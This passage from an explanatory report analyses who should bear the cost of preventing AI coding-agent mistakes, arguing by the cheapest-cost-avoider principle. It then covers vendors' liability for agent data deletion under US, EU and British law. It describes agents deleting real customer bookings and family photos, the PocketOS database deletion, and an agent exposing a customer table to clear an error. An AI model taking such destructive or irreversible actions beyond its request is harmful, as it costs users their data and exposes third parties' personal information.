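| A booking app that the shop's customers download | Possibly, with the shop owner as manufacturer | She had it made and offers it under her own name |

The Act covers the local agents that programmers adopted first but probably leaves out the browser-based builders that attract many beginners, which is nearly the reverse of what non-programmers need. If the shop owner turns her page into a phone app, she could take on a manufacturer's duties for code she can't read. The builder's vendor could supply the security work and documents she would need, but the Act doesn't make the vendor the manufacturer of her app merely because its agent wrote the code.

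### The cheapest avoider

Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that responsibility should rest with "those best positioned to prevent harm", by which they mean software makers. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a more exact version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to charge the cost of an accident to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but not those that cost more.

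Who pays for safety at first matters more because the vendor and the owner can't easily bargain over it. The vendor writes the terms, and the owner doesn't know which risks to bargain over. If bargaining were easy, the owner could pay the vendor a few cents for a snapshot, or the vendor could pay her to make her own.

Suppose the shop's builder keeps invented and real bookings in one database. When the owner asks the agent to clear out the test bookings, the agent finds that none of the six invented customers has an email address, so it deletes every booking without one, including those of 90 real customers who booked by phone. The owner couldn't have foreseen this, because she never saw the rule the agent used.

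Say such a deletion happens to one app in 200 each year and costs the owner $2,000 in lost work. The average loss is then $10 per app. Say also that a good backup would prevent four fifths of it, or $8. The figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Who takes the precaution | Yearly cost per app | Yearly loss prevented per app |
|---|---|---|
| The owner spends 10 hours, worth $30 each, learning to make and check backups | $300 | $8 |
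| A vendor with a million apps spends $500,000 on staff and 10 cents per app on storage | $0.60 | $8 |
| A vendor with 1,000 apps spends the same amounts | $500.10 | $8 |

Even if the owner knew about the risk, spending $300 to save $8 would make no sense. Her own backups would be worth the money only if a deletion cost her about $75,000 or more. If the burden stays with her, nobody takes the precaution. The large vendor gets the same protection for 60 cents because it builds the system once. CISA similarly argues that small organisations lack the expertise, money and time to protect themselves, while investments by relatively few manufacturers reach all their customers.

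For a small vendor, by contrast, building its own snapshots pays on these figures only if it has more than about 63,000 apps. But small vendors usually rent their databases from a larger company, which can spread the cost over many more customers. The database company is then the cheapest avoider for the snapshot, and the builder's job is to switch it on.

The PocketOS deletion also involved several companies. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model, Railway the database and PocketOS the token. Better training might have made the agent less likely to guess, and PocketOS could have stored its token elsewhere. But Railway's 48-hour delay works regardless of which agent makes the request or why it errs. The company that carries out an irreversible operation will often have the easiest remedy.

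Who should carry the burden depends on who knows that the risk exists, as well as on cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A vendor with a million apps can count how often its agent deletes the wrong rows, while the shop owner, who has only one app, probably learns about the danger when her own rows are deleted.

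But the vendor doesn't know whether those 90 rows are customers or leftovers from an experiment. For such cases, Calabresi suggested placing the cost on the party that can most easily make a deal with the other. This is again the vendor, because it can easily ask the owner, "Are these real customers?" If the question is clear and she answers wrongly, part of the responsibility passes to her. The same applies to deciding who should see a staff roster.

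The argument doesn't determine how much a court should award her, which depends on contracts and consumer law. It also works only if the calculation includes losses to people outside the deal. A leak of 400 phone numbers may cost the owner very little, so a vendor that counted only its customers' losses would spend too little on preventing it.

### Choice, learning and cost

Users can reasonably object that the risks are theirs to take. Somebody building a quiz for a birthday party has almost nothing to protect, and she may resent a tool that protects her guest list as strictly as hospital records. She can change a default, but that freedom is of little use if the other setting is hard to find, so the objection is a good reason to make defaults easy to change.

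User choice is a poor reason for an unsafe default, because users seldom choose one knowingly. Deng and colleagues traced only 9 of the 1,186 flaws they studied to an insecure instruction from the user, such as a request to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher. The true number may be higher, since they could count only instructions that had survived in the project's files. Still, most of the flaws came from security requirements that nobody had mentioned. Even a shop owner who accepts the risk of losing her own price list can't accept the risk of a leak on behalf of the customers whose phone numbers she keeps.

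Experts have a better claim to override the vendor. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to minimise the machinery that all users share, because one mistake in it can harm everyone and it has to satisfy the most demanding user. The flaw in Adalo's servers, which put more than a million apps at risk, is an example of such a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder would let users substitute their own machinery where possible. A vendor can carry the burden for beginners and still let a professional replace its database rules with rules she has tested.

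Strict defaults may also slow learning or drive people to looser tools. A user who never hears about databases won't learn to look after one, and if a tool refuses to publish her page, she may switch to one that doesn't check. People readily turn off protections that annoy them, as many Claude Code users have done with its permission prompts.

But those users were avoiding interruptions, and many protections don't interrupt anyone. A separate development database and automatic snapshots work in the background, and they probably help people learn, because beginners can experiment without fear of ruining their apps. The objection is much stronger against prompts, tight sandboxes and blocks on publishing, so vendors should use these sparingly and offer a fix whenever they refuse something.

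Competition is harder for a single vendor to deal with. Zabierek and Lord blame incentives that reward speed to market over customers' safety. Perhaps the best argument for a law is that it would hold every vendor to the same minimum, so none could win customers by falling below it. The Cyber Resilience Act will set such a minimum for local agents, but probably not for builders that run only in a browser.

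A vendor also can't know which data matter. A table of twelve rows might be a practice exercise or the only record of a charity's donors. The vendor can take snapshots of all data as if it were valuable, because storing an unneeded copy of a small table costs almost nothing. Setting default access is harder, because wrongly making a price list private makes a shop's website useless.

A column called `phone` strongly suggests that the data are private, but a vendor that reads customers' records to look for more hints creates a new privacy problem. It would do better to ask the owner. CISA also recommends field tests, in which a manufacturer watches how people use its security settings. A vendor that spent a few afternoons with shop owners would learn which of its questions they misunderstand.

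Careful users help pay for everybody else's mistakes. Easterly concedes in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, written when she was CISA's director, that making software safer "isn't easy or cheap". She compares it to car safety in the 1960s, when better designs saved more lives than crash response but required sustained investment.

Sixty cents a year seems a fair price even for a careful user, because her own phone number may be in a careless shop's database. Lost time is a more serious problem. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a professional whose agents take 1,000 harmless actions a day would have four needless interruptions. She benefits less from the check than the shop owner does and deals with more of its mistakes.

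Protection might also make people careless. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled much of the benefit, though other researchers have disputed the size of the effect. An owner who trusts her snapshots may well read the agent's messages less closely, but she couldn't have caught most of its mistakes by reading them. The danger is greater if she relies on a snapshot for something it can't undo, such as a leak. A vendor should therefore describe each protection's limits wherever it advertises that protection.

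### Defaults that loosen

A vendor can answer several of these objections by starting with tight limits and relaxing them as the user shows that she understands the risk. This extends CISA's loosening guide, because the tool would offer each change when she needs it. Each offer should cover one permission for one project.

The tool must not treat a user's experience as proof of understanding. If it relaxed its checks after 50 approvals, it would do so when many people have stopped reading what they approve, as Anthropic's testers did. Years of use are hardly better evidence, and someone who calls themselves a developer may not know how database permissions work.

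A short task about consequences would provide better evidence. Before letting the agent delete live bookings without a delay, the builder could show the owner a practice calendar, have the agent delete a day from it, and ask her to restore the day. If she succeeds, she knows where the restore button is and has seen what it does. The agent must not be able to do the task for her. None of the studies described here tested this design, so a vendor should try it on a small group before relying on it.

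A safeguard is often easier to check than a person's knowledge. A professional could connect her version control and a backup on another machine, and the tool could confirm that the backup is recent and that a test restore works. The tool could then give the agent more freedom with that project, because a mistake would do less damage. If the backups stopped, the tool would reinstate the old limits. The professional would avoid needless interruptions without having to prove what she knows.

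The starting limits could also depend on the data a project handles. CISA suggests templates that set many options at once according to how much risk a customer will accept, though it admits that "low", "medium" and "high" may be too simple. The vendor of an app builder could ask whether a project is for practice, for the owner's own records or for information about other people. The birthday quiz would then get loose settings from the start. If its maker later added a form that collected phone numbers, the vendor would need to ask again.

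Some limits shouldn't loosen just because the owner shows she understands them. She may choose to go without a backup of her price list, and a practice task can show that she knows what she is giving up. Her customers, though, still haven't agreed to let strangers read their phone numbers. An expert may replace the builder's access rule with her own, but the builder should test the new rule with two invented customers before removing the old one.

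## What can a user claim when an agent destroys their data?

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner uses one laptop for home and work. One folder holds 15 years of family photos, and another holds a spreadsheet of the shop's 400 customers, with their names, phone numbers and repair notes. She asks a local agent to remove duplicate files. It mistakes both folders for old copies and permanently deletes them. The vendor offers a setting that would have kept deleted files in a bin for 30 days, but it is off by default and she has never heard of it.

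She has no other backup. A recovery firm charges her 900 and recovers a third of the photos. Rebuilding the list from receipts and old emails takes her 40 hours, worth 1,200 at 30 an hour. The amounts are invented, and the currency doesn't matter. The same mistake caused both losses, but European and British law may treat them quite differently because one folder belongs to a family and the other to a business.

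### An unfair default in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

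Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, but emotional harm ordinarily can't. The $900 recovery bill counts, while the owner's grief at losing her children's baby pictures mostly doesn't. If the same default cost 5,000 users $900 each, the injury would be $4.5 million. The FTC would need evidence of such losses. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the agency's unfairness claim against the router maker D-Link because the agency had not identified anyone whose sensitive data had been accessed. Deletion is easier to prove than a risk of intrusion, since the owner can show that the folder is empty.

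The vendor's best reply is that the owner could have avoided the loss by turning on the bin or keeping a backup. In a 1988 case against the pest control company Orkin, a federal appeals court said that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they know how to limit the damage afterwards. The owner had the means, because the bin existed, but she didn't know about it and had no reason to expect that removing duplicates would erase the originals. A judge might still hold the lack of a backup against her, since nearly everybody has heard that they should back up their computer. A programmer who had read a warning and switched off the sandbox anyway would have a weaker argument.

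Weighing the benefits means comparing the harm with the drawbacks of a safer default. In 2015 another appeals court ruled against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details. It described this weighing as a cost-benefit analysis that includes how likely the harm is and what better security would cost consumers. A 30-day bin takes up some disk space and interrupts nobody, so the vendor would struggle to justify leaving it off. The result would be less clear if the safer default were a permission prompt before every command, because prompts take up a lot of time and people catch few dangerous commands.

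The FTC has applied the test to defaults. In 2011 it accused FrostWire, which made file-sharing software, of setting its Android app to share photos and documents with strangers as soon as users installed it. Users who wanted to keep most of their files private had to protect them one at a time. FrostWire settled and agreed not to use such defaults. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled a similar case. All its routers came with the user name and password "admin", and a set-up wizard for home storage suggested settings that let anyone on the internet open the files. Intruders had reached more than 12,900 customers' storage devices.

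Both cases were about files that strangers could read, so the FTC would have to extend them to cover a product that destroys its own user's files. The FTC would also have to order a specific remedy. In 2018 an appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without stating what the company had to do. An order to keep deleted files for 30 days would be specific enough.

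### Advertising a tool as safe for anyone

The FTC may find deception easier to prove. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that affects their choice. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the agency judges it by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. A slogan such as "safe for anyone, no coding needed" is aimed at people like the shop owner, who would take it to mean that the tool won't erase her photos while tidying up. The vendor couldn't defend the slogan by arguing that a programmer might read it more sceptically.

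Vague marketing such as "Build fearlessly" is harder to challenge, because the law allows some exaggeration and no one could test the slogan. Vercel made a testable claim when it stated on a help page in May 2026 that v0 blocked `rm -rf` in every mode. If a vendor publishes a statement like that and the block doesn't work as described, the user has relied on a false claim about safety.

A company can also mislead customers by leaving something out. Base44's security page both reassures customers and makes them responsible, so a regulator would probably consider which message a beginner takes away. The US Federal Trade Commission has already acted against exaggerated claims for AI. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

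### What the FTC can do for one user

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so the owner can't sue under it herself. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the agency also can't obtain refunds through the court procedure it had used for decades, and the remaining routes are slower. An FTC victory might therefore change the default for everyone but still leave her paying to recover her data.

She would need to sue under state law to recover her own money. Most states have consumer statutes modelled on the FTC Act, and many let individuals sue. But the company's terms may include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Replit gives users 30 days to opt out of arbitration in writing. Few people will do this, since they would have to expect a dispute in their first month.

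The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest vendors. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had confirmed demanding information from both companies about possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. The requested documents reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

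A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. These reports also don't establish that deleted files are among the incidents under review. The inquiry could still matter to the shop owner if it reveals how often agents destroy users' data. Only the vendors have that figure, and she would need it to prove a substantial injury.

### Strict liability for software in the European Union

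In the EU, the owner has a claim of her own under the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they took every reasonable precaution. The directive treats software as a product whether the user installs it or opens it in a browser, so it covers hosted app builders that probably escape the Cyber Resilience Act. It also covers free tools that a company supplies as part of its business. Publishing an agent's code doesn't exempt a vendor, because the exception for open-source software applies only outside commercial activity.

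Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data only if they don't use it professionally, so family photos are covered but a customer list is not. Data used even partly for work gets no protection. The rule for property is less strict and excludes only property used exclusively for work, so a laptop that a shop owner uses for both home and work is still covered. If she kept friends and customers in one address book, she would apparently lose her claim for all of it. If she had once put a family photo on the shop's website, the vendor could argue that this photo was professional data too, but could hardly say the same of her thousands of other photos.

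The amount she can claim depends on what it costs her to get the data back. The Directive covers recovery costs, so she could claim the 900. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that an earlier €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies. But if she can restore the files for free, for instance from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate. A vendor can therefore avoid many claims by including snapshots in every plan. A vendor that charges for restoring a backup has a weaker defence, because the owner then has to pay to recover the files.

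She might get nothing for the two thirds of the photos that nobody can recover. Their value is almost entirely sentimental, and the Directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany's draft followed the country's general civil law here. That law mostly reserves such compensation for injuries to a person's body, health or freedom.

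### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the owner hoped for. But a court has to consider how the vendor presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A tool sold to people who can't program should therefore be safe for them to use.

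An owner whose files were deleted can argue that she fairly expected an assistant that tidies files to move them to a bin, from which she could recover them. That is what normally happens when she deletes a file by hand in Windows or on a Mac. The vendor might answer that command-line tools have always deleted files permanently. Programmers know this, but the vendor sold her an assistant that takes requests in plain language.

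Warnings give the vendor little protection. Under the Directive, information supplied with a product can't by itself make a defective product safe, so a notice that "the agent may make mistakes" would not be enough to defeat a claim. The Directive also counts foreseeable misuse as use, if the misuse isn't unreasonable. Approving a tenth prompt without reading it seems foreseeable, given what vendors know about approval rates. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so the vendor can't avoid liability by arguing that its model is unpredictable.

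Under the Directive, a product is not defective solely because a better version exists. If the vendor turned the bin on by default a month after the owner lost her data, she would still have to show that the old default was unsafe. This rule is sensible, because vendors would otherwise have a reason to delay fixes until the lawsuits were over.

### What the owner has to prove

She has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The empty folder and the recovery bill prove the damage. The defect is harder, because she can't read the commands and the most useful records may be on the vendor's servers. The Directive provides several ways around this:

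| What the owner can show | What follows |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make her claim plausible | The court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand |
| The vendor fails to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect |
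| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The court presumes a defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes the link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or link is likely | The court presumes whichever she has shown to be likely |

The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that deletes the only copy of a photo when asked to remove duplicates seems nearly as clear a malfunction. If the user had asked it to "get rid of the old stuff", the vendor could plausibly reply that the agent had followed the request.

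In that case she would probably rely on the rule on excessive difficulty. The rule suits AI cases well because she doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She must still show that a defect was likely, and the session log might be enough if it records the agent calling the photos duplicates without comparing them.

The rule on mandatory safety requirements should become more useful in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's design rules start to apply. If a local agent shipped without a secure default setting, and a court accepted that the setting was meant to prevent this kind of loss, the user would not have to prove the defect separately.

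Several companies may be liable together. If one company's agent runs on another's model, and a flaw in the model made the agent defective, the user could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it. The user wouldn't have to work out which company was mostly to blame, which remained unclear among four firms after the PocketOS deletion.

The vendor can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, given the state of technical knowledge. Most countries are keeping this defence, but it would be hard to use for deletions because users have been reporting them publicly since 2025. The vendor can also argue that the owner was partly at fault, for example because she ignored a clear offer to turn on the bin. A court may then reduce her compensation. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect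 and the company responsible.

### Which tools and countries are covered

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

Most coding agents were already on sale by then, but vendors update them every few weeks, and an update that substantially modifies a product makes it count as newly supplied. An update is a substantial modification if it changes what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Giving a chat assistant the ability to delete files would seem to qualify. Courts will have to decide whether upgrading to a better model does too.

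The Directive also needs a national law in each country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found around August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the law firm could find. Germany finished in October, when its parliament passed the law on the 8th and the government published it on the 27th. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

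If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the owner normally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Even in countries that have adopted the new rules, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will first have to work out which software errors justify compensation.

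### Digital content rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive governs contracts between consumers and companies that supply software or online services. It applies when the consumer pays money or, in many cases, provides personal data. The product must match its description and have the qualities, including security, that consumers can reasonably expect of similar products, taking advertising into account. For a continuing subscription, the vendor has to prove that the product met this standard when the problem appeared, which helps an owner who can't examine it herself.

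A vendor can go below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortfall and she separately and expressly accepts it. A sentence within lengthy terms wouldn't be enough. Vendors could meet this rule with a clear screen before first use that says, "This tool deletes files permanently. You will not be able to get them back." Many people would then presumably choose to have deleted files moved to the bin instead.

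The remedies are modest, however. She can have the tool fixed, pay less for it or end the contract. The tool costs 20 a month, so the refund would be a small part of her recovery bill. Any compensation for the photos depends on national law.

Section 46 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 fits her loss much more closely. It applies when digital content damages a consumer's device or her other digital content, and the damage is of a kind that reasonable care and skill would have prevented. The supplier must then repair the damage or pay appropriate compensation. The digital content must be supplied under a contract, but the rule can also cover free software.

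A claim under section 46, unlike one under the Product Liability Directive, depends on whether the vendor took reasonable care. The owner could argue that it did not by comparing her agent with its competitors. Claude Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, and Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a court could well conclude that a careful vendor would have provided one or the other. As more vendors add such protections, the rest will find it harder to argue that they took reasonable care without them.

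A vendor might argue that photos the owner took herself are not digital content, because the Act defines digital content as data "produced and supplied in digital form" and nobody supplied the photos to her. A judge would probably reject this argument, since the section would then protect films she had bought but not films she had made.

If a court treated the agent as a service instead, the vendor would have to perform it with reasonable care and skill, and the Act prevents the vendor from excluding that duty. Either way, she could bring a £900 claim in England's small claims system without needing a lawyer.

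### The vendors' terms

Vendors try to limit these claims in their terms of service. According to ConductAtlas, Replit's terms provide that use of the platform is "entirely at your own risk". ConductAtlas interprets another clause as excluding even direct damages to the extent the law allows, and calls this unusually broad. Anthropic and OpenAI instead cap their liability. In 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms set the cap at $100 or six months' payments, whichever was more, and OpenAI's American terms used 12 months. For a $20-a-month subscription, the caps would be $120 for Anthropic and $240 for OpenAI.

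The terms also give the user the job of checking the agent's work. ConductAtlas' *AI Output Disclaimer and User Responsibility* summarises Replit's terms as making users responsible for checking AI results before using them. Replit's *Shared responsibility model* tells users, "You own the code Agent generates and you're responsible for it." In its table, Replit takes responsibility for generating the code and leaves the user to verify that it is correct and secure. OpenAI's terms in 2025 required users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate, and Lovable makes users responsible for the security of their apps.

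Companies that build software for a living can accept such a duty. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* place a very similar one on business customers, who can have an engineer read the code, whereas the shop owner can only check the app by clicking through it.

In the EU and Britain, a consumer isn't bound by an unfair term. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's highest court framed this test as whether the company, dealing fairly, could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term if they had negotiated it individually.

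The shop owner would be very unlikely to agree to check code for security flaws, since she chose the tool because she can't. But she can decide who may see her staff roster, and Replit reasonably argues that some choices depend on context only the customer has. The test may therefore invalidate a general duty to review but not narrower duties.

The vendor could reply that the duty describes its product, a tool that writes drafts for the customer to check. European and British law exempt terms that define the main subject of a contract from review for fairness, if they are clear. That defence would conflict with advertising that invites people who can't code to publish whatever the tool makes.

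No contract may limit or exclude a claim under the Product Liability Directive. A limit on a British section 46 claim would have to pass the fairness test, and a blanket exclusion of direct losses would probably fail. American courts enforce liability limits more readily, though some refuse when the terms are extremely one-sided. If a court strikes out a limit, the vendor loses that defence, but the owner still needs a claim under one of the other rules.

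### The customer list

The shop owner is a sole trader, so legally she and the business are one person. What she can claim depends on whether a given law looks at the data she lost or at why she bought the tool:

| Law | What has to be private | Family photos | Customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Not a strict requirement; the FTC also acts for small firms | The FTC can act | The FTC can act |
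| Product Liability Directive | The data | Covered | Not covered |
| Digital Content Directive | The contract | Tool covered if she bought it for private use | The same |
| Consumer Rights Act | The contract, wholly or mainly | Covered if she bought the tool mainly for private use | Possibly covered, on the same condition |

If she subscribed mainly to do the shop's paperwork, she probably isn't a consumer under the British Act, even if the agent deletes her children's pictures. In the EU she could still claim for those pictures under the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't matter why she bought the tool. If she subscribed mainly for private use, the British Act might even cover the customer list, since section 46 requires only that the damaged content belong to her. The vendor would have to prove that she wasn't a consumer.

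Lawmakers exclude businesses because they assume that a business can negotiate, take advice and insure itself. That is reasonable for a bank, but the shop owner and the many Lovable users who build apps for a business click "I agree" to the same terms as everyone else. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion is also meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits over professional data.

A business user is left mainly with contract law and the vendor's terms. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires some liability limits in standard business contracts to be reasonable, but a clause choosing Californian law may remove that protection. German courts also review standard terms between businesses. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, bans some unfair terms about data that one firm imposes on another, but it is uncertain whether this covers a deleted spreadsheet.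 In the United States, protection varies by state. Texas lets businesses with less than $25 million in assets use its main consumer statute, while one of California's consumer statutes covers only purchases for personal, family or household use.

A sole trader can also face a claim. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds tools with Claude Code, was preparing to release his first app for other people in December 2026. He argues that the new liability rules matter more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act does. In his view, supplying an app commercially makes someone a manufacturer, but using a tool internally doesn't. So if the shop owner gave her customers an app and it deleted their holiday photos, she might be strictly liable to them, although she can't claim for the loss of her own customer list.

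None of the deletions described earlier is known to have led to a court judgment. Vendors have good reasons to settle such cases quietly, which may keep the law unclear for some time.

### Customers whose data leaked

The rules on destroyed data offer little help to people whose phone numbers a stranger has copied. The Product Liability Directive expressly leaves leaks to data protection law. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets anyone harmed by a violation claim compensation, including for distress.

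They would usually start with the shop. Its owner chose to collect the phone numbers and decided what to use them for, which makes her the "controller", and being small doesn't exempt her. The GDPR requires controllers to make sure that personal data isn't open to an unlimited number of people by default. An unprotected `customers` table breaks that rule, but the rule binds the owner, who has never seen the table, rather than the builder whose agent made it.

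The builder is normally a "processor", a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. It has its own duty to keep the data secure, and customers can claim from it if it breaches that duty or goes against the owner's instructions. If its agent opens a table to strangers to clear an error message, the builder might have done both. The builder would argue that it supplied only the tools and that the owner published the app. If a court held the builder and the owner responsible, each customer could claim the whole amount from either, and would have reason to choose the builder because it has much more money than a business with 400 phone numbers.

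Compensation can add up when many people claim it. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which outsiders had collected data on about 533 million Facebook users. A default setting that let anyone find people by their phone number had helped them do it. The court indicated that this default had probably broken the rules. It held that losing control of one's data can be enough for compensation and suggested about €100 for that alone. If all 400 of the shop's customers claimed that amount, the claims would total €40,000.

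British customers would find it harder to claim compensation. In a 2021 ruling under an earlier statute, the UK Supreme Court refused to award compensation for loss of control alone, so customers would have a stronger claim if they could show distress or financial loss. The United States has no general federal privacy law. California lets people claim fixed sums after some data breaches, but the rule doesn't apply to most small businesses or to a list of names and phone numbers.

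The owner may also have to report the deletion of the customer list. Under the GDPR, accidentally destroying personal data is a breach even if nobody unauthorised has seen the data. The owner has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Losing a note about a customer's bent wheel probably doesn't put the customer at risk. If the list had belonged to a physiotherapist and contained patients' injuries, the therapist would have had to assess that risk, and perhaps notify the regulator, within those 72 hours.
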